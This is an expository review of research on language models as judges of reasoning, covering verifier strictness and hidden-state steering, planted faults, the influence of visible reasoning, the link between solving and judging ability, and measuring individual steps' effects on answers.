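Two judges with the same knowledge can differ in how readily they flag errors, a tendency that *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls strictness. A judge that is too lenient accepts a flawed solution, and one that is too strict rejects a correct step. The paper treats flagging the wrong step in a flawed solution as a separate kind of mistake, because the judge has correctly detected an error but misplaced it.

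When Qwen3-8B misjudged solutions on ProcessBench, its written checks often verified little. One solution simplified (x − 16 + 100) − 25 to x + 44, and the judge accepted this without redoing the arithmetic, which gives x + 59. In another, the judge rejected the correct area of 20 square yards for a rectangle of 4 by 5 yards because it was unclear which side was the length, although this does not affect the area.

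These cases suggested to the researchers that the judge leans towards a verdict before it writes the paragraph meant to justify it. They tested this by intervening on the judge's hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes at each token and uses to produce the text that follows. The judge usually writes one paragraph for each step of the solution, so they looked at the hidden state at the blank line just before a paragraph.

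They ran the judge 16 times on each of 500 flawed solutions and kept those that it accepted in some runs and correctly rejected in others. Let h_R be the average hidden state just before a correct rejection, and h_A the average just before a mistaken acceptance. The difference is a direction that should make the judge stricter:

d = h_R − h_A

During a new check, they add a multiple α of this direction to the hidden state h at each blank line, then rescale the result to its original length:

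h′ = ‖h‖ × (h + αd) / ‖h + αd‖

A larger α has a stronger effect. To make the judge more lenient, they built a second direction in the same way from sound solutions. On the MATH problems in ProcessBench, the stricter direction reduced mistaken acceptances by up to 33.3%, and the lenient one reduced mistaken rejections by up to 56.5%. The judge's explanations changed along with its verdicts. In the bandage problem that contained x + 44, the judge now identified the arithmetic error and gave x + 59.

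This is good evidence that the state before a paragraph influences the verdict. It doesn't prove that the judge has always decided by then, because a strong enough push could override a decision it would normally make while writing.

Applying the same push everywhere improved one rate but worsened the other. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained a small network to estimate from the judge's hidden states whether a solution was correct. Their method, VerifySteer, makes the judge stricter if the solution looks wrong, more lenient if it looks right, and does not adjust it if the estimate falls in between. It also skips blank lines where the hidden state already points in the chosen direction.

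The table shows results on Hard2Verify. Detection here means naming the first wrong step, and acceptance means passing a fully correct solution. FARE-20B is gpt-oss-20B with extra training as a judge.

| Judge and method | Detection | Acceptance | Mean of the two | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, basic prompt | 12.8% | 94.0% | 53% | 22.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompt to be more critical | 18.0% | 78.6% | 48% | 29.1 |
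| The same, majority of eight runs | 18.8% | 92.1% | 55% | 31.2 |
| The same, one run with VerifySteer | 21.5% | 76.2% | 49% | 33.4 |
| FARE-20B, its own prompt | 28.5% | 76.2% | 52% | 41.5 |
| FARE-20B with VerifySteer | 37.3% | 81.0% | 59% | 51.1 |

Asking Qwen3-8B to be more critical raised its detection rate by 5 points and lowered its acceptance rate by 15. This raised its Balanced F1 but lowered the mean of the two rates. The same applies to VerifySteer on this judge. It has the best Balanced F1 of the four Qwen3-8B results, while the majority vote has the best mean. But on FARE-20B, VerifySteer raised both rates, so it made that judge more accurate as well as changing its strictness.

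The majority vote recovered most of the sound solutions that the judge had rejected under the critical prompt, but it found hardly any more errors. Voting removes objections that appear in only a few runs, whereas pooling keeps them. A developer who can't change a model's hidden states can still adjust its strictness through the prompt and the rule for combining runs. Pooling suits a system that sends flagged steps to a person, while a system that deletes them automatically needs a rule that protects sound steps.

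### Deleted steps and invented facts

Altering a sound solution lets researchers compare a judge's verdicts on it with and without a fault. Madiraju (2026) did this in *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* with GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. Some versions of a solution lacked a required step, and others included an invented but plausible supporting fact. The judge had to say whether the answer followed. The table gives the share of solutions that each judge called invalid.

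| Judge | Intact | Step deleted | Fact invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | 3.3% | 22.0% | 21.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 2.0% | 4.7% | 29.3% |

The 26B judge flagged solutions with invented facts far more often than intact ones, so it was not approving everything. But it flagged solutions with deleted steps hardly more often than intact ones, and much less often than Gemma-4-E2B, the smallest model, did. Madiraju suggests that a judge can spot an invented fact by looking at one sentence, but must reconstruct the derivation to notice a missing step.

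Accepting a solution with a missing step can be reasonable. Suppose a baker makes 4 trays of 12 rolls and sells 30, and a solution calculates 4 × 12 = 48 and then 48 − 30 = 18. If someone deletes the first calculation, a reader can still see where the 48 comes from, and the answer still follows. The judges had to assess whether it did, and the prompt didn't require every step to appear. But an examiner who requires full working would mark the solution down, and so would a developer who wants traces that people can check easily.

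The low rates for deleted steps therefore show that the judges were insensitive to omissions, but not that they accepted invalid reasoning. To distinguish the two, a study would have to ask explicitly whether any step was missing and include deletions that no reader could fill in. The missing case in the Hard2Verify proof, for example, leaves the conclusion unsupported.

The effect of model size is also uncertain. The 26B model ran in a compressed 4-bit form and on different software from the other three. The two Qwen models flagged so little that their results are almost no help in judging which fault is harder to find.

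The same study found a related pattern when models answered questions themselves. One problem gave no price for items belonging to a character called Jones. When the question added that Jones was born in Ohio and asked for the total in dollars, the model replied that the total couldn't be determined. When the question instead added a price of $3 each, the model multiplied by 14 and answered $42. The source problem supported neither addition. Across 150 problems with a named character, Gemma-4-26B objected to 90.7% of the useless additions and 78.7% of the usable ones, while Gemma-4-E2B objected to 85.3% and 55.3%.

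Madiraju acknowledges that using the price is a fair response to a question that says "given that". But the comparison suggests that models look for missing support mainly when the calculation can't continue without it. This would also explain why a judge passes a solution whose remaining steps still lead to the answer.

### How visible reasoning changes a verdict on the answer

A judge assessing only a final answer may still read the reasoning behind it. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested whether this helps. Qwen3-8B answered 500 factual questions from the Natural Questions collection and got 23.2% right. Ten judges then assessed the answers both with and without the reasoning.

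The paper gives mistaken acceptances and rejections as shares of all answers. Converted into detection rates for wrong answers and acceptance rates for right ones, the results for five of the judges are:

| Judge | Detection, answer only | Detection, with reasoning | Acceptance, answer only | Acceptance, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 14% | 84% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 42% | 26% | 94% | 94% |
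| GPT-4o | 70% | 71% | 89% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55% | 77% | 91% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 92% | 91% | 56% |

The reasoning led Qwen3-8B to accept most of the wrong answers. In one case, the trace placed the song "21 Guns" on the wrong Green Day album, then named the wrong person as the girl in its video. Everything after the first mistake was consistent, which seems to be enough for a weaker judge to accept the answer.

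Claude Sonnet 4.5 instead became stricter, detecting many more wrong answers but also rejecting 44% of the right ones. Its plain accuracy rose from 75.8% to 84.0% because most of the answers were wrong, but its balanced accuracy fell from 81% to 74%. Of these five judges, only DeepSeek-V3.1 improved on both measures. A correct answer can come from flawed reasoning, so a judge that finds a flaw still has to decide how much it matters.

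On easy mathematics, by contrast, plain accuracy can make a judge look better than it is. On GSM8K, where 94.0% of the answers were right, Qwen3-8B's plain accuracy rose from 75.2% to 94.6% when it was given the reasoning. But it then accepted 99.0% of all answers, and accepting every answer would have scored 94.0%.

When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the traces, all the judges, including the strong ones, accepted more answers with the reasoning visible. In every condition, the judges had to give a verdict without first writing any reasoning of their own. Judges that can check a trace before deciding might be harder to persuade.

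Tu and colleagues also inserted irrelevant statements into the traces, such as the fact that the Earth orbits the Sun once every 365 days. They put four true statements at the start of each trace in a set where 44.8% of the answers were right. The share of answers accepted fell from 91.0% to 61.0% for Qwen3-8B, from 48.6% to 18.4% for GPT-4o, and from 24.4% to 1.0% for DeepSeek-V3.1, which therefore rejected nearly every right answer. The same statements had less effect at the end of a trace.

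The insertions didn't change the answers, so a judge that followed its instructions should have ignored them. The judges reacted to the irrelevant material, but the experiment doesn't show that they could have pointed it out. They may only have become more doubtful of a strange-looking trace. Making the statements false had no consistent further effect. GPT-4o accepted slightly more answers after four false statements at the start (23.4%) than after four true ones. Some judges don't react to odd content and accept text with no reasoning in it at all, and larger models haven't reliably avoided this.

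### Natural and planted faults

Only natural faults can show how many of a model's real mistakes a judge would catch. Even then, the result applies only to the kind of model that wrote the solutions, as the fall in scores from ProcessBench to Hard2Verify shows. The labels are also open to dispute. Experts couldn't agree on a verdict for many of the ProcessBench candidates, and if every annotator missed a false step, a judge that finds it is marked wrong.

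Planted faults make it easier to see what caused a verdict. The 26B judge rejected 2.0% of intact solutions and 29.3% of the same solutions with an invented fact, so the added fact caused the difference. Natural errors don't allow such a clean comparison, because a flawed solution usually differs from a sound one in many other ways. But the researcher decides what counts as damage, and an alteration may not be a fault, as the deleted steps show. An inserted sentence may also stand out in style, making it easier to detect than a natural mistake.

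Results from the two approaches agree most closely on omissions, which judges missed in competition proofs, word problems and the moral explanations that Park and colleagues edited. Because the tests differ so much in material and method, this weakness is unlikely to come from the design of any one of them.

Irrelevance and redundancy have been studied much less than error. ProcessBench and Hard2Verify have no labels for either. DeltaBench has human tags for usefulness, but He and colleagues scored the judges only on finding errors. Tu and colleagues inserted irrelevant facts, but their judges assessed the answers. The remaining evidence is mainly the constructed thoughts for irrelevance, which are easy to recognize, and a few comparisons with human labels for redundancy, such as the 88% agreement that Liu and colleagues found on whether a step was useful.

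The DeltaBench tags would allow a direct test. A judge could mark the sections of each trace that don't help, and researchers could compare its marks with the annotators'. They would have to separate the useless sections that contain errors from those that are correct but add nothing, because a judge could do well on the first group and still fail to recognize redundancy.

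## Does a better solver make a better judge?

On average, models that solve more problems are also better at judging solutions, but this link nearly disappears on hard problems. A model that can solve a problem may still accept a wrong solution to it, especially if a strong model wrote it.

The broadest evidence comes from *Variation in Verification*, in which Zhou and colleagues used 15 models from 2024 and 2025 as both writers and judges. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and one was GPT-4o. The researchers took 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 on college-level knowledge and 901 on reasoning in ordinary language from 12 public tests. Each model attempted every problem 64 times. The judges assessed eight of those attempts, four right and four wrong where possible, and the researchers measured acceptance and detection separately.

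### Hard problems and the acceptance rate

Zhou and colleagues defined a problem's difficulty by how often the 15 models solved it, then sorted the problems into four equal groups. Acceptance rates rose steadily from the hardest group to the easiest, while detection rates showed no clear trend.

One explanation is that judges work out their own answers and get more of them wrong on hard problems. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball to hers, and the task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. After Alice's move, two of the six balls in Bob's bag have the colour she moved, so the answer is 2/6, or 1/3. Qwen2.5-3B got this right. GPT-4o, as the judge, decided that only one particular ball would make the bags match and gave the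 answer as 1/5, although one ball out of six would give 1/6. It then rejected the correct solution.

To see how common this was, the researchers had GPT-4.1-mini read a sample of GPT-4o's verdicts. In the hard set, 39.1% of the wrong rejections contained a mistake in the judge's own work on the problem. The measure is loose because GPT-4.1-mini also counted partial solutions and single claims about what was true.

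Some of the other rejections may have been justified, because the judge was prompted to identify any mistakes, while a response counted as correct if its final answer was right. Faulty steps behind a right answer are more common on harder problems, as in ProcessBench, so even a judge that made no mistakes would reject more "correct" responses to those problems.

### Errors by stronger writers

The writer's strength had a large effect on detection. To compare writers fairly, Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every model had made at least one wrong attempt. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B detected 68% of the errors by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Acceptance rates were mostly above 70% and rose slightly with the writer's strength.

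In one example, Qwen2.5-72B, acting as the judge, rejected one wrong solution and accepted another to the same problem. Paul and Jesse each pick a number at random from the first six primes, and the problem asks for the probability that the sum is even. The sum is even if both pick 2 or both pick an odd prime, so the probability is 1/36 + 25/36 = 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed the cases correctly, but then added the odd sums as well and concluded that the probability was 1. The judge identified the contradiction, calculated 13/18 and rejected the solution. GPT-4o left out the case where both pick 2 and answered 25/36. The judge repeated this faulty argument and accepted the solution, although it had shown that it could solve the problem.

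The researchers also checked 98,782 wrong responses for crude faults (self-contradictions, basic mistakes and missing final answers). Stronger writers made fewer of them, which helps explain why their errors are harder to detect. The two other causes are harder to measure. Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B come from the same developer, and judges tend to be lenient towards models from their own family, though nearly all the judges showed the same decline. Some responses marked wrong may also be right, because the official answer is faulty. That would affect stronger writers more, because they make fewer real mistakes.

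The decline also appeared with the much larger Qwen3-235B as judge, with two Qwen3 models in reasoning mode, and when the prompt told Qwen2.5-72B to solve each problem first. Solving first should help whenever the judge gets the right answer, so the last result suggests that strong writers' wrong answers more often match the judge's own, or that the judge sometimes accepts the text's answer even when its own answer differs.

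A judge can therefore be more useful with a weaker writer. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-9B's success rate was 10.3 percentage points below Gemma2-27B's. After GPT-4o removed the attempts it judged wrong, the gap fell to 2.5 points. With strong writers, GPT-4o was little more useful as a filter than Qwen2.5-7B, because both missed many errors.

### Solving ability and problem difficulty

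Across all problems, a judge's balanced accuracy rose almost linearly with its own solving rate. On medium problems, which the 15 models solved 40 to 50% of the time, the correlation between solving and judging was above 0.9. But on hard problems, which they solved 10 to 30% of the time, better solvers were hardly better judges. Balanced accuracy on these problems levelled off at around 65% in mathematics and barely rose in the other two subjects.

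Zhou and colleagues suggest that a judge needs a certain level of solving ability to judge hard problems reliably, and that none of their models had reached it. Solving ability is also a poor guide to judging ability on the easiest problems. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly all of these, but their balanced accuracy as judges differed by about 10 points.

### Judging as re-solving

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, give a simple mathematical model of a judge that relies on its own answer. They make three assumptions:

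1. The judge works out its own answer, which is right with probability c. Given the question, this answer doesn't depend on the candidate's.
2. There are k possible answers. If the judge is wrong, it is equally likely to have chosen any of the k − 1 wrong ones.
3. The judge accepts the candidate's answer only if it matches its own.

The judge accepts a correct answer whenever it has solved the problem, so its acceptance rate is c. It accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake, which happens with probability (1 − c)/(k − 1). Therefore

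balanced accuracy = ½ × [1 + c − (1 − c)/(k − 1)]

This is better than guessing only if c is greater than 1/k. With four options, the judge must solve more than a quarter of the problems.

Suppose a judge solves 60% of problems, and its wrong answers match a wrong candidate answer 20% of the time, as they would with six possible answers. It assesses 100 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. It accepts the 60 correct answers that match its own and rejects the other 40. It also solves the problem for 60 of the wrong answers, and rejects all of those. For the other 40, its own answer is also wrong, and it accepts the 8 that match. It therefore rejects 92 of the 100 wrong answers, and its balanced accuracy is 76%.

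This judge makes five times as many false rejections as false acceptances. Many real judges instead accept too much incorrect reasoning. Qwen2.5-72B missed 83% of Qwen3-32B's errors. The R1-Distill judges, whose prompt told them not to solve the questions, rejected incorrect thoughts at a lower rate than they could solve questions.

Shared mistakes can't fully explain such a pattern. Even if the judge in the example always made the same mistake as the candidate, it would accept only 40 of the 100 wrong answers. Under the first and third assumptions, a judge's detection rate can't be lower than its solving rate on the same problems. Its balanced accuracy must lie between c (if its mistakes always match the candidate's) and (1 + c)/2 (if they never do).

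The approximate figures that Zhou and colleagues give for mathematics allow a rough check:

| Judge | Problems | Solving rate | Balanced accuracy if re-solving | Actual balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Hard | 40% | 40–70% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | Hard | 60% | 60–80% | 70% |
| A weaker solver | Medium | 50% | 50–75% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | Medium | 80% | 80–90% | 75% |

On medium problems, Qwen3-32B did worse than a judge that always trusted its own answer would have. It probably accepted some wrong answers to problems it could solve. The figures are rounded, and wrong attempts come more often from the harder problems in each group, so the 5-point gap isn't conclusive. But in the last two rows, a solving rate 30 points higher also came with a balanced accuracy only 5 points higher, while judging by re-solving, with no shared mistakes, would have added 15.

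A judge that sometimes accepts the text without solving the problem itself would produce this pattern. If the judge in the worked example re-solved half of the problems and accepted whatever it read on the rest, it would accept 80% of correct answers but reject only 46% of wrong ones. The judge may be more likely to re-solve a problem when it encounters a contradiction. In the primes problem, it calculated its own answer after encountering one, but not when the argument read smoothly.

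There is also evidence that judges re-solve the questions themselves. In Zhou and colleagues' study, judges did worse than chance on hard reasoning questions, some of which had only three options. A judge that accepted every answer would score at chance. But a judge that re-solved three-option questions and always got them wrong would reject every correct answer and accept half of the wrong ones, for a balanced accuracy of 25%.

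One of these questions asks whether it follows from the premise that platypuses are mammals that they are reptiles. The official answer is "Uncertain", because the premises don't rule out being both. Qwen2.5-72B judged the candidate's reasoning mostly correct but rejected it because the model's own answer was "No". So a judge can give its own answer too much weight on one problem and too little on another.

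### Testing the re-solving model

Chen and colleagues tested the formula on Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. They measured how often a judge scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 50%, and for yes-or-no verdicts the measure equals balanced accuracy. They treat the formula as an upper bound, because random noise and shared mistakes would both lower this percentage.

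| Task | Judge | Solving rate | Predicted ceiling | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics, five options | Sonnet | 26.7% | 54.2% | 48.9% |
| Factual questions, free answers | Sonnet | 56.7% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| Factual questions, free answers | Haiku | 63.3% | 81.7% | 63.4% |
| Graduate science, four options | Sonnet | 62.6% | 75.1% | 73.5% |
| Graduate science, four options | Haiku | 54.0% | 69.4% | 79.4% |

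Four of the five scores are below the ceiling. This supports the model only modestly, since a judge that ignored its own answer and judged badly would also score below it. The result for research mathematics is stronger evidence. Sonnet solved little more than the 20% of problems expected from guessing, and its verdicts were no better than chance. Four judges from other companies were also near or below chance on these problems.

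Haiku beat the ceiling on graduate science. The test had only one response per question, so correct responses came mostly from easy questions and wrong ones from hard questions. A judge could therefore score above 50% just by recognizing which questions were hard. The candidate's reasoning may also have helped Haiku reach answers it couldn't have found alone, in which case its solving rate would understate how well it could judge.

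On the factual questions, Haiku was the better solver but clearly the worse judge. Solving rates also depend on how researchers count unfinished attempts. Sonnet solved 84.0% of the science questions it finished, but 62.6% of all the science questions. A developer who chose a judge by the first figure would expect too much, because the questions a model fails to finish are often the ones it can't solve.

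### Questions the judge gets wrong

Another way to study the link is to compare a judge's performance on questions it can and can't answer. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) collected 1,200 responses from six models to questions on mathematics, reasoning, business and finance. Three analysts marked each response using a human-checked reference answer, and the researchers dropped the 13% without a clear verdict.

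Five of the models then judged the responses. The table shows their agreement with the analysts as Cohen's kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

| Judge | Questions it got right, no reference | Questions it got wrong, no reference | Questions it got wrong, human reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
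| Phi-4 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, all five judges agreed less with the analysts on questions the judges themselves had got wrong. The human reference raised agreement sharply on these questions, so the judges mainly lacked the right answer. The questions are probably also harder in general, which might have made the responses harder to mark.

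When GPT-4o had to pick the correct response from a pair, having its own answer as a reference raised kappa from 0.78 to 0.86 on questions it had answered correctly, but lowered it from 0.30 to 0.16 on those it had answered incorrectly. MT-Bench also used references written by the judge itself, and Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of GPT-4's 40 reference answers in mathematics and reasoning were wrong or inconsistent.

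GPT-4o reached a kappa of only 0.46 when marking single responses without a reference, even on questions it had answered correctly. *S2J* (2025) calls this kind of failure the solve-to-judge gap and defines it as the probability that a model misjudges responses to a problem it can solve. To reduce this gap, the paper trains judges to write their own solution before the verdict and rewards them for getting both right.

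Better solvers may also be no better at rejecting mistakes like their own. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* compared 21 models as judges on nine sets of problems. Judges that solved more of the problems were more accurate overall, but they accepted more of the wrong solutions from themselves or their own model family, and only slightly fewer of those from other families. Larger judges consistently accepted more of the correct solutions, but how often they accepted wrong ones followed no steady trend and often increased.

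Using several strong judges may not help much either, because their mistakes overlap. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading models used as judges were worth only about two independent votes.

### From whole answers to steps

These studies mostly concern verdicts on whole answers. *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026) covers individual steps. GPT-4 and GPT-5 attempted 800 problems from two parts of ProcessBench, one with grade-school problems and one with problems from the harder MATH collection. In a separate task, the models had to name the first wrong step in a given solution or report that there was none. The table shows how often they judged correctly.

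| Judge and problems | Problems it had solved | Problems it had not solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, grade school | 48.6% | 6.6% |
| GPT-5, grade school | 50.2% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4, MATH | 61.5% | 23.0% |
| GPT-5, MATH | 70.5% | 24.6% |

The differences could come from the mix of sound and flawed solutions, so they are weaker evidence than they seem that solving helps a model judge steps. On MATH problems, GPT-4 was right about 72.9% of the sound solutions and only 10.0% of the flawed ones. Even if solving a problem had no effect on these rates, GPT-4's accuracy would still be 61.5% on solved problems and 23.0% on unsolved ones if 82% and 21% of their solutions, respectively, were sound. Such different shares of sound solutions are plausible, because problems that GPT-4 can't solve were probably also too hard for the models that wrote the solutions. Comparing solved and unsolved problems separately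 for sound and flawed solutions would settle whether solving helps.

The very low scores on flawed solutions are also doubtful. GPT-5 identified the first wrong step in only 4.8% of the flawed grade-school solutions, but scored 62.7% on the much harder Hard2Verify. Step numbering may partly explain the low score. ProcessBench numbers steps from 0, so a judge that starts from 1 will be off by one. In a solution for tan 315°, GPT-4 found the same mistake as the annotators, a claim that sine is positive and cosine negative in the fourth quadrant, but it got no credit because it labeled the step 3 instead of 2.

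The solving scores look wrong too. GPT-5 reportedly solved only 30.5% of the MATH problems, but on MATH-500, a sample of MATH, even the smallest R1-Distill model answered 71% of the questions correctly all five times it tried them.

The individual cases are more informative. In one, GPT-4 solved a problem about counting a person's good days but flagged a later miscount in the given solution instead of the step the annotators had marked. In another, it failed to find 1/a + 1/b when a + b = 7 and a³ + b³ = 42, but correctly accepted a sound solution. That is weak evidence of skill, because GPT-4 accepted most sound solutions. Still, checking this one is much easier than finding it. The solution uses the identity

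a³ + b³ = (a + b)³ − 3ab(a + b)

With the given values, this becomes 42 = 343 − 21ab, so ab = 43/3 and 1/a + 1/b = 7/(43/3) = 21/43. A judge can verify each line even if it would never have produced the identity itself.

For this reason, a model's solving rate doesn't limit its judgment of steps the way it limits a judge that only compares answers. Chen and colleagues exclude cases where an easy local check is enough, such as checking one step of a given proof. A step in the middle of a solution also usually has no final answer to compare.

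The effect of the writer's strength probably carries over to steps. GPT-4o's mistake in the primes problem was a single step, the claim that both numbers must be odd, and Qwen2.5-72B explicitly approved it. A judge labelling the steps one by one could make the same mistake, since the rest of the solution agrees with that claim. Hard2Verify's low detection rates on steps by strong writers also suggest this, although its problems are harder too.

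None of these studies tested irrelevant or redundant steps. A judge can recognize a repeated line without being able to solve the problem. Deciding whether an unfamiliar approach will help is more like solving the problem, so a better solver might have more of an advantage there.

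## Do the labels match a step's effect on the answer?

Most of the tests so far compare a judge's labels with human marks, planted faults or known answers. Researchers can also measure a step's effect on the model that wrote it, by checking whether including the step makes the model more likely to reach its answer. Judges predict this effect poorly, partly because it is hard to see in the text and partly because a step can be true, relevant and logically necessary without changing the outcome.

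### Measuring the effect

To measure a step's effect, researchers take the trace up to that step, have the model finish it many times, and count how often it reaches a particular answer. They then do the same with the step included. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, describe the comparison with three terms from reinforcement learning. The value, V, is the probability of reaching the answer from the text before the step. Q is the probability after the step. The advantage is the difference between them:

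A = Q − V

The paper's opening example has two similar self-checks from one trace on a competition geometry problem. The first is about a possible error in the setup of the problem, and the second is about a possible error in the coordinates of point A. The first check had no effect. The second uncovered a wrong sign and raised the probability of the correct final answer from about 0.52 to about 0.94, an advantage of 0.42. With 50 rollouts from each position, about 26 of those starting before the step reached that answer, compared with about 47 of those starting after it.

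Researchers can measure a step's effect on the probability of the correct answer or of the answer the model actually gave. Du and colleagues call the second measure self-advantage and use it for most of their results. The two measures are the same if the model was right, but they can have opposite signs if it was wrong. Suppose an algebra mistake raises the probability of the model's wrong answer from 10% to 80% and lowers the probability of the correct one from 85% to 15%. The mistake has a self-advantage of 0.70 and an advantage of −0.70 for the correct answer. Self-advantage therefore measures a step's influence on the model's answer, whether that influence is good or bad.

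### Separating an effect from chance

Fifty rollouts give only a rough estimate. If the true probability is 50% both before and after a step, the two estimates will typically differ by about 0.1 by chance. The researchers would have needed about 392 rollouts at each of two neighbouring positions to reliably detect a real change of 0.1 between them.

They pooled neighbouring positions instead. The value often stays level for many steps and then jumps, so they used an algorithm that divides a trace into level stretches. A stretch of 25 steps has 1,250 rollouts, enough to detect a much smaller jump. They call a step consequential if there is at least a 95% probability that the value jumps there by more than 0.1, up or down, and if they can attribute the jump to that step alone.

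The labels are stable. When the researchers split the rollouts in half, 97 to 99% of the steps they selected with one half also passed with the other, compared with 10 to 36% when they tested every step separately. But the method misses many smaller effects. In simulations, it found about half of the jumps of 0.15, three quarters of those of 0.2 and 96% of those of 0.3. The researchers also discarded about a quarter of the jumps that were large enough because they couldn't tell which of several steps was responsible.

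Du and colleagues call all the remaining steps "uninformative", meaning that they don't measurably change the model's answer. Such a step can still be a correct and detailed calculation, whereas Yang and colleagues use the word for steps with no content specific to the problem. "Inconsequential" is a clearer name for Du and colleagues' category.

### How rarely one step changes the outcome

The main data come from three small models, Qwen3-1.7B, 4B and 8B, with thinking mode off. Each answered 180 mathematics problems ten times. In the main test set of responses by the 1.7B model, 1.8% of steps were consequential. The share was 2.3% on AMC 23, a competition the researchers kept separate, and about 0.5% when the model's thinking mode was on.

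Often the model was already likely to succeed when it started writing. In 24% of the 1.7B model's responses without thinking, the probability of the correct answer was clearly above one half from the first step to the last. With thinking, this rose to 61%. Larger models also had more such responses. The better a model is at a fixed set of problems, the less any single step can improve its chances, so the share of consequential steps can fall even if the reasoning is excellent.

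An experiment with moral questions shows how hard it is to tell from the text whether a step affects the answer. Qwen3-1.7B, with thinking on, read 100 anecdotes and decided whether the person telling each one was in the wrong. A second version of the prompt included a hint that an expert thought the person was not in the wrong. With the hint, the share of responses with at least one consequential step fell from 58% to 15%, and the model's agreement with the expert's view rose from 37% to 95% of cases. The model still wrote about 16 steps per response, only slightly fewer than without the hint. In one example, it weighed the arguments on both sides at length, although the probability of its final answer was close to 100% throughout.

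In correct responses written without thinking, expressions of doubt and checks were the kinds of step most likely to affect the answer. With thinking on, calculations and expressions of doubt were the most likely to do so. *Thought Anchors* (2025) reports that, in two R1-Distill models, planning and managing uncertainty mattered more than calculation or recalling facts. It measures a sentence's effect by how much the whole distribution of final answers changes when the model writes a different sentence in its place. Du and colleagues object that this measure does not show which way the answers moved and can rise because of shifts between answers that are of no interest.

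The two studies reach different conclusions about calculation, but both suggest caution about rules like the one from Nie and colleagues, which usually counts a check of correct reasoning as redundant.

### Judges asked to predict the effect

Du and colleagues used Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and the newer Qwen3.6-27B as judges. Each judge received the question, the correct answer, the full response and one step from it, then rated the step's advantage from −1 to 1. The prompt included a definition of advantage, a warning that most steps are routine, and an instruction to consider how likely the answer was before and after the step. These conditions are favourable because a judge asked only whether a step is "useful" might not consider the model's chances of answering correctly.

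To score a judge, the researchers ranked the steps by the size of the effect the judge predicted and averaged the precision over all detection rates. A random ranking scores about 0.02, roughly the share of consequential steps. Even a perfect judge would score below 1 because the labels contain sampling noise. They estimated a ceiling of about 0.6 by using half of the rollouts to predict labels based on the other half.

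On the main test set, scores rose from 0.021 for the smallest judge to 0.065 for the best judge, Qwen3.6-27B. On AMC 23 they rose from 0.027 to 0.080. The ceiling was about nine times the best judge's score on the main set and six times its score on AMC 23. Qwen3.6-27B is smaller than Qwen3-32B, so its newer training probably contributed to the improvement along with size. The study didn't include any of the leading closed models of 2026, which may do better.

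The researchers also tried having the judges estimate the probability of the final answer after each step, then subtracting neighbouring estimates. The resulting scores were near chance for judges of every size, probably because most true differences are close to zero, so small errors in the estimates obscure them.

The judges were also poor at predicting effects on the correct answer. On the main test set, only Qwen3.6-27B scored above chance (0.013 against 0.005).

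### Critics trained on rollouts

If the text reveals which steps matter, a model trained on measured effects should learn to find them. Du and colleagues trained critics from the same four models to predict the value at each position, using 80% of the data from five collections of problems. They then calculated the advantage from the critics' predictions. The table gives the range of scores across the critics. Average precision is the score described above, and its range covers both the main set and AMC 23.

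| Measure | Correct responses | Ceiling | Incorrect responses | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 | 0.18–0.32 | about 0.6 |
| Precision in the top 0.5% of steps, main set | 8–16% | 72% | 55–60% | 61–62% |
| Precision in the top 0.5% of steps, AMC 23 | 18–29% | 56% | 55–72% | 61–62% |

The critics' most confident choices were about as accurate as the noise in the labels allows in incorrect responses, but mostly wrong in correct ones. The researchers suggest that obvious mistakes are easier to recognize than the steps that make a solution work. They also point out that incorrect responses often have a consequential last step, in which the model states an answer that the earlier reasoning didn't lead to. A critic can do well on these responses by flagging the last step without understanding the rest.

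The 1.7B critic was about as good as the 27B one on the main set. Du and colleagues infer that the text contains little usable information about a step's effect, since a larger model should otherwise have extracted more. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because all the critics learned from the same limited data. The pattern was similar when Qwen3-8B wrote the responses.

Influential steps are harder to spot in correct responses than in incorrect ones when a step's effect is measured by self-advantage, but this may not hold for every measure. For effects on the correct answer, the critics' scores were lower overall, from 0.028 to 0.092 on the main set, and larger critics scored higher. Relative to chance, the critics did at least as well on correct responses as on incorrect ones.

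### Steps that are needed but have no effect

A logically required step can have zero advantage. Suppose a model has to multiply 17 by 24 and writes 17 × 20 = 340. The next step is 17 × 4 = 68, followed by the total, 408. If the model reaches 408 in every rollout, whether or not the text already includes 17 × 4 = 68, V and Q are both 1. The written solution needs that step, but its advantage is zero because the model was certain to work it out anyway.

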